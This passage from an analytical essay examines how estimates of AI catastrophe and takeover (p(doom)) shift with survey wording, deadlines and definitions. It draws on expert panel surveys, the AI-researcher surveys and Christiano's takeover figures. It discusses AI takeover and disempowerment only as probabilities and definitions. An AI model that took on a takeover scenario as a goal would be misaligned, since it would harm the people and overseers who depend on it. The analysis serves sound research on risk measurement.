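Because the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about three dates, their Wave 9 answers also indicate whether they expect the danger to pass. The rapid-progress medians for a global catastrophe were 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Between 2030 and 2050, the chance of escaping falls from 99% to 95%, so the risk per decade is

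1 − (0.95 / 0.99)^(1/2) ≈ 2.0%.

Between 2050 and 2100, it is

1 − (0.90 / 0.95)^(1/5) ≈ 1.1%.

The period from the survey to the end of 2030 lasts only about four and a half years, but it too works out at roughly 2% per decade. The table sets these rates beside those for slow progress:

| Period | Per decade, slow progress | Per decade, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to end of 2030 | 0.2% | 2% |
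| 2031 to 2050 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.2% | 1% |

Under slow progress, the rate more than doubles after 2030, perhaps because powerful AI could still arrive in the 2030s or 2040s. Under rapid progress, AI can already match or surpass the best humans by 2030, but half of the century's risk comes after 2050. The experts therefore don't place nearly all the danger within ten years of such AI arriving. They seem to expect the danger to lessen but last for generations, which is closer to Thorstad's picture than to a brief crisis.

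However, these rates come from medians of separate questions, and the middle person on one question may not be the middle person on another. Imagine a panel of three experts:

| Expert | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per decade after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 10% | 1.7% |
| B | 5% | 6% | 0.2% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 5.6% |

The medians are 5% and 10%, the same as LEAP's, and imply a risk of about 1.1% per decade after 2050. None of the three experts believes the rate is that low, and their median rate is 1.7%. To find the median rate among its own respondents, the institute would have to calculate each person's rate first, as it did for AI's share of all catastrophic risk.

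Rounding also affects these rates, because people tend to give answers such as 1%, 5% and 10%. If the experts' median for 2050 had been 4% instead of 5%, the rates would be 1.5% per decade before 2050 and 1.3% afterwards, which is hardly a fall. The apparent halving of the risk per decade is therefore weak evidence that experts expect the danger to pass.

### From the arrival of powerful AI to a calendar date

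An after-arrival estimate becomes a calendar estimate only with a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive. For each possible arrival year a, one multiplies the chance of arrival in that year by the chance that disaster follows in the time left before the deadline T, then adds up the results:

P(disaster by T) = Σ P(arrival in year a) × P(disaster within T − a years of arrival).

Suppose someone gives a 20% risk of extinction within ten years of arrival and a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2040. Every arrival up to 2040 leaves at least ten years before the end of 2050, so the risk by then is at least

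0.60 × 0.20 = 12%.

This is a minimum because powerful AI might also arrive in the 2040s and cause extinction before 2051. If the chance of arrival in the 2040s is 15%, this adds at most 3 percentage points. An earlier arrival could also lead to extinction more than ten years later but before 2051.

The calculation assumes that the 20% applies specifically to arrivals before 2040. Many people think an early arrival would be more dangerous because it would leave less time to prepare. Someone who is sure that powerful AI will arrive eventually might give a 30% risk if it comes by 2040 and 5% if it comes later. Their average risk is also 20% (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 5%), but their risk by 2050 is at least 18%.

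LEAP's experts expect a later arrival than the person in this example. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming most of the panel does agree before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that this will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60% by those dates.

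With these dates, a 20% risk within ten years of arrival implies a risk of at least 4% by 2049, 8% by 2060 and 12% by 2075. The person who gave powerful AI a 60% chance by 2040 reached 12% by 2050, 25 years earlier. The two agree about how dangerous powerful AI is once it exists, but in a list of estimates for 2050, the one who expects it sooner would look far more pessimistic.

The experts' dates may be too late. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, their median forecast was that the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year would take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours. If the experts moved all their arrival dates ten years earlier but still thought powerful AI was just as dangerous, the 12% would apply by 2065.

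### Buterin's 12% and a critic's 60%

In August 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a p(doom) of about 12% on the podcast *Doom Debates*. He also put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A critic replied with 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050. Their estimates of extinction by 2050 are close, but the critic's estimate of doom is about five times Buterin's.

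The critic focused on the probability of extinction by 2050 given doom. If extinction by 2050 counts as doom, this probability is at least 75% (9 ÷ 12) on Buterin's figures and about 17% (10 ÷ 60) on the critic's. The critic thought 75% far too high and compared it with Christiano's 2023 estimates of a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time. Those estimates imply at most a 43% chance (20 ÷ 46) that most humans die, given doom. The chance of extinction by 2050 would be lower, because some people might survive a disaster that killed most of humanity and because powerful AI might arrive too late for extinction to follow by then.

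It is also worth asking what each of them expects if humanity gets through to 2050:

| | Doom | Extinction by 2050 | Chance of some other doom, if no extinction by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin | 12% | At least 9% | At most 3% (3 ÷ 91) |
| Critic | 60% | 10% | 56% (50 ÷ 90) |

Buterin's estimate of a 9% risk of extinction over 25 years is equivalent to about 3.7% per decade. If that rate continued, the risk by 2100 would be about 25%. His figure for every kind of doom is only 12%, so if that figure has no deadline, he must expect the danger to fall steeply after 2050. He seems to think that the period of high risk, which Ord calls the Precipice, will be short.

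The critic's remaining 50 percentage points could come from later extinction, from permanent disempowerment without extinction, or from both. Buterin may not count disempowerment as doom. If so, much of the gap comes from how they define doom, and the two could expect nearly the same future. The podcast's usual question doesn't help settle this because it specifies no outcome or date. Its host, Shapira (2026), opened a later episode by asking the streamer Destiny, "what's your P(Doom)?"

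### When the outcome is settled and when people die

A delay between losing control and dying could also explain part of the critic's gap. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone in 2054, humanity would not be extinct by 2050, but it might already have lost any chance of preventing extinction. Ord's point of no return, when the outcome is settled, can therefore come before the date when people suffer the disaster.

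Extinction can't happen before it is settled, so the probability that humans are extinct by a given date is never higher than the probability that their extinction is settled by then. If the delay between the two is always L years, then

P(extinct by t) = P(extinction settled by t − L).

Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an AI takeover in 2040 and expects any such takeover to cause extinction in 2055. Their estimate of extinction risk is zero by 2050 and 20% by 2060, even though they see a 20% chance that humanity's fate will be settled by 2050. If asked only about extinction by 2050, they would give the same answer as someone who thought AI was harmless.

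Some stated estimates concern when people die, and others concern when the outcome is settled. Hubinger's claim is of the first kind, since it is about AI killing all humans within ten years. Christiano's 46% is of the second kind, because humanity could irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of powerful AI and suffer the consequences much later. Shlegeris's 35% is for a takeover within ten years, which would probably settle who controls the future but might leave the number of deaths undecided for decades.

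The rates can also move in opposite directions. In the 2040 takeover example, the chance of losing control is highest in 2040 and then falls to zero, because the takeover has either happened or failed. The extinction rate stays at zero until 2055. A graph of expected deaths would therefore not show the danger until 2055, fifteen years after the last chance to prevent it.

Deaths are easier to count than losses of control, but a government that wants to know how long it has to act needs the date of the loss of control, which comes earlier. If it knew only that the risk of extinction by 2050 was close to zero, it could reasonably conclude that it had until 2050 to act, but in the example it would have only until 2040.

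## How survey wording changes the answers

When two people's estimates differ, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from their views and how much from the questions they had in mind. A survey can separate the two by giving different wordings to random groups from the same population. If the groups are large, their average views should be nearly the same, so any sizeable difference between their answers comes from the wording.

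In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on AI risk, surveying 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). About 15% of the people they contacted took part. To avoid attracting mainly worried researchers, they didn't mention risk in the invitation and offered most respondents $50.

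### Three versions of one question

Nearly every respondent saw one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed only in the cause and the period they specified. The last column of the table comes from the journal version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in 2025 under the same title.

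| Cause | Period | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The version about loss of control drew higher answers than the first, with a median twice as high and a mean 3.2 percentage points higher. It should have drawn lower answers, because it covers only some of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. It excludes, for example, people deliberately causing extinction with AI that obeys them. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap between the means less than once in a hundred surveys. The 2022 round, with far fewer respondents, had the same two medians and a similar gap between the means (15.7% and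 20.5%).

Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that the narrower wording describes a scenario, AI escaping human control, that respondents might not have thought of when they read "future AI advances". This resembles the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more probable than a vaguer one that includes it.

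Some respondents may also have taken the loss of control for granted and estimated only what would follow, which would give a higher figure.

Adding "within the next 100 years" had little effect. The median stayed at 5%, and the mean fell by 1.8 points, which could be chance. The share of people giving at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%, which is more likely to be a real change but is still small. The small effect is surprising because, at a constant rate, a 14.4% risk over one century would become 27% over two and close to 100% with no deadline.

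Perhaps respondents expected most of the danger to come within a century. That would fit their combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047. Or perhaps people who read a question without a date think only a few decades ahead. If so, many undated p(doom) figures have an implicit time limit, and it would be a mistake to read them as covering all of time.

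AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, argues in its *FAQ* that the overlap between the versions implies a minimum for the total risk. It reasons that if some researchers give at least 5% to the risk within a century, and others give at least 5% to one specific cause, the whole group must put the total risk at 5% or more. This assumes that people would give a broader question at least as high an answer as a narrower one, and the result for loss of control suggests that they often don't. The conclusion still holds, because the median answer to the broadest version was also 5%.

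### The five-level question

Respondents also answered a question that assumed "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. Grace and colleagues defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for 2,704 people:

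| Overall impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (for example, human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 75%, so quoting the medians as the typical researcher's forecast leaves a quarter of the probability unassigned.

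The median for "extremely bad" is 5%, the same as for two of the three extinction questions. Grace and colleagues think this might mean that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined were extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The means differ more, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the broadest extinction question. If anything, the mean for "extremely bad" should be higher, because the five-level question assumes that very capable AI will exist, and "extremely bad" seems to cover at least as many outcomes.

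The format may explain part of this gap. Someone who would give extinction 15% when asked about it alone might give it less when they also have to assign probabilities to the other four levels. Some respondents may also have considered permanent disempowerment only "on balance bad".

AI Impacts has since acknowledged that the answers don't show how much probability researchers give to literal extinction. It sees some evidence that the share is low, because several respondents described other outcomes in their comments. Reporting that AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstates their answers.

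The two kinds of question also suggest different trends. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean estimate for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the mean answer to the broadest extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could report that researchers' fears had dropped by a third or that nothing had changed, depending on which question they cited. Only 149 people answered that extinction question in 2022, so a real fall of up to about three points could have gone undetected.

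AI Impacts ran another round in 2024. In its October 2025 *FAQ*, it promised results soon, but its blog lists none, so the 2023 round is still the latest with published results. The 2023 estimates are now three years old, but the comparison between wordings doesn't depend on their being current.

### Tasks, occupations and odds

Wording made a much larger difference when Grace and colleagues asked about dates. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the dates should be close because an occupation consists largely of tasks.

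Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about tasks and occupations drew different answers. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those who forecast the automation of all occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of the obstacles to automation.

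Another experiment changed only the form of the answer. Respondents who named the year by which all tasks had a 50% chance of being automatable put it 17 years away on average. Those who instead gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% only after 34 years.

These differences affect any doom estimate that depends on when powerful AI arrives. If someone estimates a 20% risk of extinction within ten years of its arrival, the date for tasks implies a risk of at least 10% by 2057, while the date for occupations implies that level of risk only by 2126.

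The largest wording effect comes from a study by the organisers of the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. They asked college graduates about existential risk from AI in two ways, and the answers differed by a factor of nearly a million. The group with the much lower answers had first seen examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". The study made both changes together, so it doesn't show which one mattered.

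AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny chance. A person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% would probably enter 0% or 1%, and many of the researchers gave figures well above 10%. The effect has also appeared in only one study, as far as AI Impacts knows. These are good arguments against the suggestion that 5% is a badly rounded tiny number, but they are less convincing against the possibility that many people have no settled number in mind and base their answer partly on the question's format.

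AI Impacts also reports that people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little about them, with medians of 9% and 5%. Thinking more about the subject doesn't seem to lead people to very low estimates, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

### What summit attendees meant by "disempowerment"

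In the February 2026 survey mentioned earlier, people due to attend a summit on existential security estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave figures from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%.

This question sounds like the 100-year version in the survey of AI researchers, but it doesn't mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war. One said that most of their probability came from effects of technology such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. The question also doesn't require disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, so milder losses of control might count.

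The attendees' comments show that they disagreed about what permanent disempowerment means:

- One didn't count a future as disempowerment if considered human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone.
- Another counted only futures in which humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. Deliberately handing power to a successor species with many of those values didn't qualify.
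- A third put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such a future might not be bad at all.
- A fourth found the term hard to define, and wondered how far most people control what they do with their time even today.

The third respondent thinks people can be disempowered in a good future. The second would say that people haven't been disempowered if they chose to give up control and their values survive. The question also covers extinction, and the first comment leaves it unclear whether a future without present-day humans would count as that.

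These readings can produce very different answers from the same forecast. Suppose a respondent expects:

- extinction: 8%
- humans survive, but they lose control and their values no longer matter: 12%
- humans survive and deliberately hand control to AIs that act on human values: 30%
- humans keep control: 50%

The answer is 50% if any permanent loss of control counts, but 20% if human values must also be lost. This 30-point gap is nearly as wide as the range that contained the middle half of the real answers. The attendees may still have expected different futures, but we can't tell from their figures alone how much they disagreed.

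The attendees' median was five times that of the AI researchers, and the wording doesn't explain that difference either. The attendees included leaders of organisations that work on existential risk, and people rarely build a career around a danger they consider negligible. One critic of the survey thought the organisers had invited people from a cluster of views that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Requiring attendees to consent to publication may have narrowed the group further.

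### New wording and a new audience at Harvard

A survey at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 produced even higher figures. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people before and after the event, which included a talk by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. The median estimate for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

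Kestin and Soares took their question from the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. But they added an instruction to assume that AI companies would continue "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which turns the answer into a conditional probability. Consider someone who gives a 50% chance of catastrophe if nobody intervenes and 10% if somebody does, and who thinks intervention is 60% likely. This person would answer 50% at Harvard, but the original question calls for

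0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.26.

They also replaced the blank space for a number with seven ranges. The middle range, 40–60%, was described as "roughly a coin flip", and the lowest covered everything under 5%. Respondents who are unsure may be drawn to the middle of such a scale. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has to choose the same range as someone who thinks it is 4%.

The audience was different too, because its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. More than two years of rapid AI progress had also passed since the researchers answered. Kestin and Soares list these differences. Their results can't show how much the added assumption raised the estimates, or that the public is more worried than AI researchers.

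Another of their questions shows how much answers can differ between audiences when the wording is the same. It asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, in the exact words of a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 participants agreed. With the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed in a July 2023 poll, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Wording can't explain these gaps, but the dates differ, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audience.

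The comparison between the answers before and after the event is more informative, because the same people answered the same question. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them and 6 lowered them. Among the 15 with little prior knowledge of the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their answers and the rest kept theirs the same. The event probably changed what people reported, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The organisers could have tested the effect of the "unimpeded" assumption by giving half the audience the question without it.

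### LEAP's vote shares, reported as probabilities

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

The experts were forecasting shares of a vote, not giving either probability. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out, the question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress made by then. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

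Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability p, and expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and a share b if it doesn't. The average share the expert should expect is then

p × a + (1 − p) × b.

With a 10% chance of rapid progress, and shares of 80% and 15%, this comes to

0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.215.

The expert would answer about 22%, more than twice the probability they give to rapid progress. A colleague would give the same answer if they were certain that progress would not be rapid but expected 22% of the panel to say it was. The answer is sure to equal an expert's probability of rapid progress only if the whole panel would report rapid progress when it happened and nobody would report it when it didn't.

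The best answer depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average. If it penalised the size of the error instead of its square, the expert in the example should answer 15%, because they consider that vote share 90% likely.

Panelists choose the "best match" from only three scenarios, so someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes still has to predict votes for one of the three. A vote for "slow" doesn't mean that everything in the slow scenario has happened.

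After critics raised the problem, the institute changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This corrected the description, but nobody can tell how many respondents understood the question. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

The institute asked about the panel's votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. One of the critics suggested asking first for each person's own probability and then separately for a forecast of the panel's verdict, which would allow scoring without hiding what the experts believe.

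The mistake matters for estimates of doom because calculating an overall figure requires weighting LEAP's later forecasts of catastrophe by the probability of each scenario. If rapid progress has a 10% chance, as in the example, the median forecast of 5% for a catastrophe by 2050 in that scenario adds 0.5 percentage points to the overall figure. Using the predicted vote share instead of the 10% would add about 1.1 points.

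## Reporting separate probabilities for bad and good futures

A single probability, however clearly worded, is not enough for someone who thinks AI could go wrong in several ways. The best-known set of separate probabilities comes from Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment work at OpenAI. In April 2023 he quoted a few numbers on a podcast, saw people misinterpret them, and published a short post that answered each version of the question separately.

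### Christiano's figures from 2023

Christiano distinguished a bad future from extinction. He also distinguished deaths caused by AI from other deaths soon after its arrival, when rapid technological change might lead to, for example, a far more destructive war. He counted an outcome as an AI takeover only if people had also failed to build AI systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them. He thought a takeover would be bad on average, though perhaps not terrible in every case.

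*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* lists his figures and their parts:

- AI takeover: 22%. This is 15% for AIs that humans build and 7% for smarter AIs that those AIs build later.
- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. This is 11% because of a takeover and 9% for other reasons, such as war or terrorism.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This is the 22% for takeover, the 9% for other mass deaths and 15% for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia or "driving ourselves crazy".

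The three totals overlap, since the 11 points for deadly takeovers are part of all of them. Splitting the totals into outcomes that exclude one another gives a list that adds up to 100%:

| Outcome by ten years after powerful AI | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die | Stated directly | 11% |
| Takeover, but most humans are still alive | 22 − 11 | 11% |
| No takeover, but most humans die | Stated directly | 9% |
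| No takeover or mass death, but irreversible damage of some other kind | Stated directly | 15% |
| None of these | 100 − 46 | 54% |

The table assumes that every takeover in the 22% happens within the ten years. Christiano expected nearly all the takeover risk to fall in that period, but his 7% was for a takeover "some day further down the line". He also said his views weren't precise enough to separate earlier takeovers from later ones. If 2 of the 7 points belonged to later takeovers, the second row would fall to 9% and the last would rise to 56%.

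The third row also assumes that any disaster killing most humans would do irreversible damage. By "most humans" Christiano meant more than half, and humanity might recover from a war that killed 60% of people. He still counted the whole 9% as irreversible damage. He later explained that he had treated such a disaster as about equivalent to extinction, which he thought was "kind of close to true".

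All these figures allow for the efforts Christiano expected people to make. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would raise his probability of a takeover by AIs that humans build from 15% to about 50%. If that neglect went on indefinitely, he would put the probability of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80–90%. He doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent condition, since companies would take some precautions just to make a product that works.

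Even readers who studied the figures closely made mistakes with them. The critic who answered Vitalik Buterin's 12% with 60% also divided Christiano's 11% by his 22% and wrote that, on Christiano's view, most people die in only half of takeovers. But the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, and a takeover could kill most people after that. If Christiano gave another 3% to takeovers that kill most people later, the share would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. His figures therefore imply that at least half of takeovers kill most people, with no upper limit on the share.

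### How the press and public lists quoted him

Christiano's post appeared on 27 April 2023. Most of the press coverage came about a week later and used the podcast instead of the post. On the podcast, he had given a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and about a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level.

Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, kept the range and its outcome together in the headline and quoted the 50-50 figure further down. Al-Sibai, in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, dropped the lower end of the range and changed the outcome to "AI apocalypse". Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023) led with 50% and "doom", and gave the 10–20% just below. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for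 humanity?* also used 50% in its headline. People who read only the headlines could have thought Christiano's estimate was 20% or 50%, depending on the outlet.

The 10–20% roughly matches Christiano's estimate in the first row of the table, and the 50% is close to his 46%. However, 24 of those 46 percentage points involve no AI takeover. A commenter who had been calling the whole 46% "AI risk" wondered what else to call it, because Christiano didn't regard most of it as coming from AI. The same commenter had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%.

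Buterin's critic used the 46% as Christiano's estimate of doom, and the public list of p(doom) estimates rounds it up to 50%. A footnote to the list gives about 20% each for takeover and human extinction, but Christiano's 20% was for the deaths of most humans, which is a lower threshold. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, has listed him with a note that cumulative risks "go to 50%" at human-level AI. The note doesn't specify which risks.

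Christiano gave new figures in November 2026, two months after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a Toronto lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. On a podcast the following week, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". That figure allows for some slowing down, and he would put the risk significantly above 10% if developers went as fast as they could.

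EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) kept the two periods separate and included the condition. Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) gave both the number and the one-year period in its headline. But Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026) opened with even odds of a takeover "over the next year or so", which shortens Christiano's period by about two years, and mentioned the condition only later.

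Another remark from the lecture shows how a ranking can be misread as a probability. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Dellinger (2026) put this remark in the headline, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, while Wells's subtitle was "AI will probably kill most of us". The most likely of many causes can still be improbable. If someone has a 25% chance of dying in an AI accident, 20% of dying from heart disease, 15% from cancer and smaller chances of everything else, AI is the most likely cause of death, but they have a 75% chance of dying from something else.

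Even Christiano's figures for takeover are hard to compare between 2023 and 2026. His 22% had no calendar date, and he has since changed the definition. In Toronto he described a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals being in control, with anyone trying to stop them as powerless as one person against the American military. This definition leaves out whether the AIs share human values, so a benevolent AI that nobody could stop would count as a takeover under his 2026 definition but not his 2023 one.

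His new figures also come with different conditions. He told Patel that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down, whereas his 10% for takeover allows for slowing down. Dividing the 10% by the one-third, which gives about 30%, therefore understates the chance that a superintelligence would take over if developers don't slow down. His figure for takeover without a slowdown is "significantly more than" 10%, so if only a superintelligence could take over, that chance must be well above 30%.

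### A split of 2.6% and 8%

A blogger who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025 gave two figures and showed how one of them came about. The first is for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, which requires five things to happen:

- someone builds superintelligent AI agents (90%)
- ordinary training fails to align them (30%)
- more sophisticated alignment methods fail as well (30%)
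- AI has no near miss that leads people to shut it down (40%)
- AI is able to kill or disempower everyone (80%)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the overall figure is

0.90 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 0.026.

The blogger's second figure is about 8% for people using AI, in the near future, to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in some other way. If the two outcomes don't overlap, their probabilities total 10.6%, and three-quarters of that comes from the second.

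The blogger uses "p(doom)" for the 2.6% alone. On a public list, that number would appear next to Christiano's 50%, which is almost twenty times as high but includes permanent dystopias and wars as well as takeovers. It would be fairer to compare the 2.6% with Christiano's 22% for takeover, which is about eight times as high, and the 10.6% with his 46%, which is about four times as high. The estimates would still cover different periods, and Christiano's 46% includes some kinds of damage that the blogger may not have had in mind.

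The meaning of a separate figure can also change within a single essay. The blogger describes the 2.6% as the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, but later calls it a credence in extinction. The calculation supports only the broader description, because its last step includes disempowerment.

### What the remaining 54% contains

It would be easy to read Christiano's last row as a 54% chance that things go well. However, the row is only what remains after the bad outcomes he listed, and it could contain many others:

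- a disaster that kills 40% of humanity, or about 3.2 billion people, after which civilisation recovers
- permanent damage that happens more than ten years after powerful AI arrives
- a dystopia that lasts a very long time but eventually ends
- a world much like today's, with the same wars and poverty

It is also unclear where he would put a world in which nobody ever builds powerful AI. If he assumed that someone will build it, the table doesn't cover that world.

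The long dystopia comes from a comment on *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model*. The comment objects to treating "good future" and "irreversibly messed up future" as the only possibilities, and imagines AI keeping a single immortal dictator in power. Whether the damage is permanent depends on the dictator's psychology over thousands of years. The dictator might become kinder with age, forget old grudges, or learn from ten thousand years of reading the classics. If the tyranny ended after a thousand years and a good civilisation followed, the future would not be irreversibly damaged, but few people would want to bring it about sooner.

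The bad outcomes are not equally bad either. Christiano said a takeover might not be objectively terrible, so some futures in the 11% for takeovers with survivors could be better than some in the 54%.

### Chance of survival and value of survival

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's Better Futures model, published by Forethought in 2025, gives the futures without a catastrophe a value of their own. It multiplies two numbers:

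expected value of the future = chance of surviving × average value if we survive.

"Surviving" here means avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. The scale runs from 0, for a future in which humanity doesn't survive, to 1, for the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

Suppose the chance of surviving is 80% and the average value if we survive is 10% of the best. The expected value is

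0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08.

If humanity were certain to survive but the average value of surviving futures stayed the same, the expected value would rise to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If the chance of surviving stayed at 80% but every surviving future were as good as possible, it would rise to 0.80, a gain of 0.72. On these numbers, making surviving futures as good as possible would add 36 times as much expected value as making survival certain.

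The factor of 36 depends on the choice of inputs. If surviving futures had an average value of 90% instead of 10%, removing all risk to survival would gain 0.18, and perfecting those futures would gain 0.08. The factor also measures the room for improvement, which may have little to do with how easy improvement is. Raising the chance of survival by a tenth, from 80% to 88%, increases the expected value by 0.008, and so does raising the average value by a tenth, from 10% to 11%.

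Christiano's table leaves open how valuable the future would be given survival. If his 54% were the chance of surviving, the expected value in the model would be about 0.05 with an average value given survival of 10%, and about 0.49 with an average of 90%. Someone could accept all his probabilities and believe either average. The model fits his table only approximately, because his figures cover ten years after powerful AI instead of a century, and because some takeovers would count as survival in the model if the AIs went on to create something valuable.

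One objection is that the model in this form has no place for failures that are worse than nothing. It gives everything outside "survival" a value of 0, but a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. Suppose that 2 of the 20 percentage points for failure belong to a world as bad as the best future is good, with a value of −1. The expected value is then

0.80 × 0.10 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.06.

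Eliminating that 2% chance would gain 0.02 even if the world ended instead. In the original example, gaining that much required eliminating the entire 20% risk to survival.

An average can also hide futures worse than extinction. An average value of 10% might mean that every future in which humanity survives is mediocre, or that 55% of them are as good as possible and 45% are as bad as the others are good (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10). Most people would consider these prospects very different. Readers of Christiano's post raised the same problem when they asked how he would divide his non-deadly dystopias, since a surveillance state is much less bad than endless torture. His table has no row for futures worse than extinction, but a list of separate probabilities could easily include one.

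### The size of AI's impact and whether it is good

A large impact from AI could be wonderful or disastrous, though people often describe optimists as expecting a large impact and sceptics as expecting a small one. In April and May 2026, Wave 8 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, included separate questions about the size and direction of AI's impact.

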